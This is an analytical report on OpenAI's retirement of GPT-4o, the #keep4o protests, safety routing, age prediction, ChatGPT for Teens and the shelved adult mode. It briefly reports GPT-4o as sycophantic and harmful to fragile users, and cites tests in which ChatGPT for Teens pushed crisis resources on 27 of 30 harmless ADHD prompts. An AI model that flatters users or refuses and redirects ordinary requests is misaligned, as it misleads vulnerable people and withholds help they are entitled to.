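| Continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to routing and other changes in behaviour | 21% |
| More control over which model they used | 20% |
| Fairer notice and adequate replacements | 12% |

Routing was a substantial grievance but not the main one, though a post could make more than one demand. Among the posts that opposed changes in behaviour, 39 percent argued that the alternatives were not as good, and only 15 percent appealed to users' rights. Many of these users seem to have minded the switch mostly because they disliked the model they were switched to.

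These shares are approximate. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, not of themes or demands, against other models and a human researcher. The posts also come from people active enough to use a campaign hashtag, and their accounts averaged almost ten posts each.

### An opt-out, a fixed model and a visible label

A clear label would have been the easiest demand for OpenAI to meet. OpenAI could have told users about each switch and the reason for it without sending any distressed person back to GPT-4o. Some users might have been upset to learn that ChatGPT had classified them as at risk, but many were upset anyway when they discovered the switches on their own.

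Users in the Reddit session asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn the router off. That would have ended the false alarms for anyone who opted out, but some of the people who most needed protection would have opted out too. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever and see no reason to keep a safeguard on. The #keep4o movement later asked for a "Safety Waiver", which has the same weakness.

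The petition against routing asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as a separate model and never have GPT-5 answer in its place. Another petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, proposed a "Legacy Access" toggle or a "Classic Mode" with no end date. This would have required OpenAI to keep running a model that it considered harmful to some users.

The petitions also give a rough idea of the protesters' priorities. The petition against routing had 513 signatures by June 2026, while the largest petition to keep GPT-4o had 21,900 within days of the model's removal, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. Publicity accounts for some of the gap, but the gap also fits Wu's finding that more people cared about losing the model than about having it interrupted.

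### How GPT-4o ended

In the October livestream, a user asked whether adults would be able to keep GPT-4o permanently. Altman replied, "We have no plans to sunset 4o," but said OpenAI would not promise to keep it until "the heat death of the universe". He ended by saying there were no plans to retire it "currently".

Three months later, on January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Its stated reasons were that newer models now had the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

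The #keep4o movement called Altman's answer a deliberate deception to keep people subscribing over the holidays. It offered no evidence that OpenAI had already decided in October to retire the model, and Altman had described the company's current plans without guaranteeing anything. The complaint about notice is much stronger, because Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August and subscribers got 15 days.

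The individual subscribers who had campaigned for GPT-4o had the least time to prepare for its retirement. OpenAI had told developers in November that the version used in ChatGPT would leave the API in mid-February, according to the movement's release. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

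The protesters tried to repeat their success of the previous August. PiunikaWeb reported that users planned demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The movement also called for a mass cancellation of subscriptions on the day of GPT-4o's removal. When Altman appeared on the TBPN podcast on February 6, a host said that thousands of messages about the model were coming in. OpenAI removed the model despite the protests.

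Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users tried to rebuild their companion through the API, where GPT-4o remained available. But the most recent fixed version there dates from November 2024, as Wu points out, and OpenAI withdrew the later one on February 17. So even users with the technical skill could not keep the exact model they had been talking to.

### What the 0.1 percent shows

OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1 percent represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. The #keep4o movement assumed about 800 million users, which would make it about 800,000.

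The movement's main objection is that most users could not have chosen GPT-4o, and it is right. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* quotes a PC Mag article noting that free users had no choice but to move to GPT-5.2. If, for example, 5 percent of daily users had a plan that included GPT-4o, then 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could select it, and if 10 percent did, it would be 1 percent. A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o only occasionally.

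The effect of rerouting is harder to judge. OpenAI referred to users "choosing" GPT-4o, so it may have counted people who selected the model even when another one answered. But by January the router had been interrupting GPT-4o conversations for four months, and some people had probably stopped selecting a model they could not rely on. Users also had to select GPT-4o themselves because it was no longer the default.

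Even after a generous correction for access, GPT-4o's daily users were probably a small minority of subscribers, so these problems don't make the figure a "manufactured statistic", as the movement called it. The figure is reasonable evidence that few people would notice the model's removal. It is a poor measure of how many would have used GPT-4o if it had been free to everyone and OpenAI had not interfered with their choice of model, and it doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who kept using it.

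## Altman's promise to treat adults like adults, and what age prediction delivered

Eleven days before Turley confirmed the routing, Altman promised adults more freedom. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) set out three principles for ChatGPT (privacy, freedom for users and protection for teenagers) and admitted that they conflict. OpenAI's staff described the second as "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, he wrote that ChatGPT does not flirt much by default but should if an adult asks. He also wrote that it should not explain how to commit suicide but should help an adult write a story in which someone does.

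Teenagers would get neither, because Altman put their safety ahead of privacy and freedom. To tell them apart from adults, OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. When in doubt, OpenAI would "play it safe" and apply the under-18 rules. In some cases or countries it might also ask for an identity document, so some adults might have to prove their age to get the freedom Altman was offering. He called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. The post did not mention routing, which OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier.

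On October 14, after more than two weeks of complaints about the router, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Many protesters had been saying the same thing. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, he said OpenAI had now managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised that an upcoming version would behave "more like what people liked about 4o" (Fortune, 2025) and that verified adults would get erotica in December.

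Most of the reaction was to the erotica. The investor Mark Cuban argued that parents and schools would shut ChatGPT out if there was any chance of children reaching explicit material. The next day, Altman responded to the backlash by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). In a livestream on October 28, he called the erotica example one of his "many stupid mistakes" and said he had meant to make a broader point about letting people use ChatGPT in different ways.

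### Two reasons for routing

During the same livestream, a user asked Altman to revoke the routing policy for all consenting adults. He answered that OpenAI had an obligation to protect minors, as well as adults who were "not in a frame of mind" to choose what they really wanted. According to the event's transcript, he said that most adults could use a model like GPT-4o without trouble, but that people in fragile psychiatric situations could get worse while using it.

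Age verification alone could never have ended routing. A passport can show that someone is 40, but not whether they are in the middle of a manic episode. To protect adults in crisis, OpenAI would still need to detect distress in what they write, which is what the safety router was for. Altman made roughly this point when he said that adults would get more freedom as OpenAI became better at verifying age and at telling a real crisis from an ordinary conversation.

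His other answers were less careful. He said OpenAI had moved some GPT-4o conversations to another model "before we have all of the age gating that we'd like", which made the switching sound like a temporary measure until age checks were ready. Another user asked whether adults would get the older models back without "rewriting" (probably a transcription error for "rerouting"), and Altman said, "Yes." Listeners could reasonably have concluded that adults who proved their age would no longer be rerouted.

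A user also asked about signing a waiver that released OpenAI from liability. Altman refused, saying the company would not do "the equivalent of selling heroin" even for someone who had signed one. The comparison is poor, since he had just said that most adults could use GPT-4o safely. His concern about people's state of mind is a better argument, because a person in crisis could sign a waiver as easily as they could switch off a setting. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, as DIGIT reported.

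### Did OpenAI show that it had fixed the problem?

Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, doubted Altman's claim that the company had mitigated the mental health problems. In a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he described a text-based role-playing game that one of OpenAI's customers ran on its models. In 2021, Adler's team found that the game's stories often turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children. By one analysis, over 30 percent of players' conversations were explicit. OpenAI then banned erotic uses. Adler wrote that the company had worried mainly about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, and that it had lacked the tools to manage this safely.

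Adler argued that if OpenAI believed it was now ready, it should "prove it". He proposed regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, similar to the safety data that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish. On October 27, almost two weeks after Altman's announcement, OpenAI released its first estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis. Adler called this a small step and objected that OpenAI had left out earlier figures, so nobody could tell whether things had improved.

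OpenAI's October tests of the retrained GPT-5 are a partial answer. They found that the model's replies had improved, but OpenAI published no figures over time showing whether fewer users were becoming delusional or dependent.

Other critics were more concerned about children. Jenny Kim, a lawyer at Boies Schiller Flexner, accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs" and asked how it would keep children away from adult material. In its reply to Fortune, OpenAI pointed to the age-prediction system it was building. Much of the promise to adults now depended on how well that system worked.

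### How age prediction works

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on personal ChatGPT accounts on January 20, 2026, and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. Anyone who gives an age under 18 when signing up gets the teenage settings immediately. For everyone else, a model estimates whether the account probably belongs to a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses, which include how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and switches it on automatically* (2026), by August the company claimed to use more than 2,000 signals and described this as minimally invasive of privacy.

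If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. OpenAI says it also chooses "a safer experience" when it has incomplete information or is not confident about someone's age. An adult cannot avoid this by giving a date of birth, because the estimate can override it. The estimate can also change, so a longtime user of the adult version may suddenly lose it. OpenAI then emails them and prompts them to verify their age.

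An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can keep using their account, but with much the same content limits that parental controls put on a teenager's account. OpenAI's January list of limits also included depictions of self-harm, so a novelist could lose help with the kind of story Altman had used to explain adult freedom. These settings stay on until the age estimate changes or the person proves their age, whereas the safety router changed the model only for individual messages.

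To remove the teenage settings, an adult opens the account settings and completes a check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie and document within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms that the person is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teenage settings and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

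OpenAI promised in January that misjudged users would "always" have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. According to its help page as of November 2026, adults whom a new estimate has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but others have to check whether their account is eligible. Because of a bug, the mobile apps also show the option to some people who cannot use it. The settings menu does not offer verification to accounts that OpenAI already regards as adult, so most adults cannot verify their age before a mistake happens.

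Age prediction reduces adults' privacy in two ways. OpenAI analyses the behaviour of everyone whose age it predicts, including adults it classifies correctly. Adults it mistakes for minors must also give a face scan or identity document to another company, Persona, or accept the restrictions. The trade publication Biometric Update described this appeal process as ordinary selfie-based age verification under a new name. Persona's short retention period reduces the risk of a leak but does little for adults who object to handing over a face scan at all. In some places, OpenAI also makes users verify their age to comply with the law, regardless of its own estimate.

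### How often it gets people wrong

Age prediction can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The best figure available covers only the first error and comes from internal results reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which the system classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of under-18 users at 100 million a week, so a 12 percent error rate would let about 12 million of them use ChatGPT as adults.

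The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of roughly 10 percent from internal testing, but does not separate adults mistaken for minors from minors mistaken for adults, so the rate for adults alone is unclear. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* mentions complaints from misclassified adults but does not give a number.

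In August 2026, a child-safety expert said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had not published how often its age prediction misclassifies adults as teenagers or teenagers as adults. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If about 900 million of them are adults, each percentage point of error would put 9 million adults under the teenage rules.

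If OpenAI treats more borderline accounts as teenagers' accounts, it will catch more minors but also restrict more adults. Altman accepts that tradeoff with his rule of playing it safe. Without knowing how often the system mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults, outsiders cannot tell how many adults it wrongly restricts for each teenager it catches.

### ChatGPT for Teens

Being mistaken for a minor had greater consequences for adults from August 18, 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The company automatically enrols anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It expected to finish most of the rollout within two weeks (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*), with full availability in Australia expected on September 8 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT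 for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*, 2026).

The new version goes beyond blocking sexual material. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It may also respond to a request for a quick answer by steering the person towards its tutoring mode. An adult enrolled by mistake would lose much of what GPT-4o's admirers had valued and might get homework reminders as well. (They would also stop seeing advertisements.)

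Common Sense Media, a group that evaluates technology for children, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch with more than 4,000 prompts. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but had serious gaps elsewhere. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT pointed to a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource in reply to 74 percent of these prompts, down from 77 percent before. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, although ChatGPT more often told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

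The teenage rules can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), even though the experts thought none of the prompts called for them.

The testers also set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, answered that some accounts had been linked for longer than that.

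OpenAI's objection weakens the test of the alerts but has little bearing on ChatGPT's replies. A better reason for caution about the replies is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The fall from 77 to 74 percent is too small to blame on the new teenage mode, but missing about a quarter of the serious cases is a problem whatever the cause.

For adults, the most telling test was of age prediction itself. The group registered several accounts with an age of 19 and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some testers said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

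A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time, and the group tested only a few accounts. The result is still hard to reconcile with a policy of treating users as minors when their age is in doubt. OpenAI asked adults to accept some mistakes so that it could protect teenagers, but in this test a teenager who lied once about their age would have avoided the protections.

### What happened to adult mode

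Adult mode was supposed to loosen restrictions for adults while age prediction protected teens. OpenAI first moved its launch from December 2025 to early 2026 while it refined age prediction, according to Push.fm's *OpenAI rolls out age-prediction system on ChatGPT to protect younger users*. In early March it postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". A spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the planned version would allow sexual conversations in text only.

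Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper, as Android Authority noted, and said it wanted to research the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

The reports gave several reasons. The Next Web wrote that engineers had trouble teaching the models to write sexual material without also producing illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality. Some employees doubted that the project fit OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the risk to the company's reputation. Errors in age prediction also made it harder for OpenAI to promise that it would keep children out.

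OpenAI had also said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In January, the council unanimously opposed the plan. Its members warned of unhealthy emotional dependence and said minors would find ways to access the erotica, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. One member feared OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach".

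These were good reasons to delay, but they make Altman's October announcement look premature. He had given a launch month before OpenAI had a reliable age check or its experts' advice. OpenAI's decision to study emotional attachment first supports Adler, who had asked for evidence before the company relaxed its rules.

Shelving adult mode affected more than erotica. In the October livestream, a user complained that even mild conflict in fiction triggered ChatGPT's filters, and Altman said adult mode would make creative writing "much more permissive in many categories". The reported objections to sexual content and emotional attachment have little to do with violence in fiction. OpenAI could have loosened the rules for violence or dark themes in fiction separately, but it had presented those changes to adults as part of adult mode.

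In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica still found no launch date for adult mode, and requests for erotic content still ran into ChatGPT's existing limits (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). Altman's main promises to adults had fared as follows:

| Promise | Made in 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More choice over ChatGPT's personality | October 14 | Delivered |
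| Erotica for verified adults in December | October 14 | Shelved, with no launch date |
| Much more permissive creative writing through adult mode | October 28 | Adult mode never launched |
| Older models for adults without rerouting | October 28 | No opt-out announced before GPT-4o's retirement |
| "Quite a lot of flexibility" for age-verified users | October 28 | Verification removes the teenage restrictions |

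Age prediction has changed the last promise most. Altman had presented proof of age as a way for adults to gain new freedoms. Now an adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager uses proof of age to get back the version of ChatGPT that other adults have without showing their face or passport.
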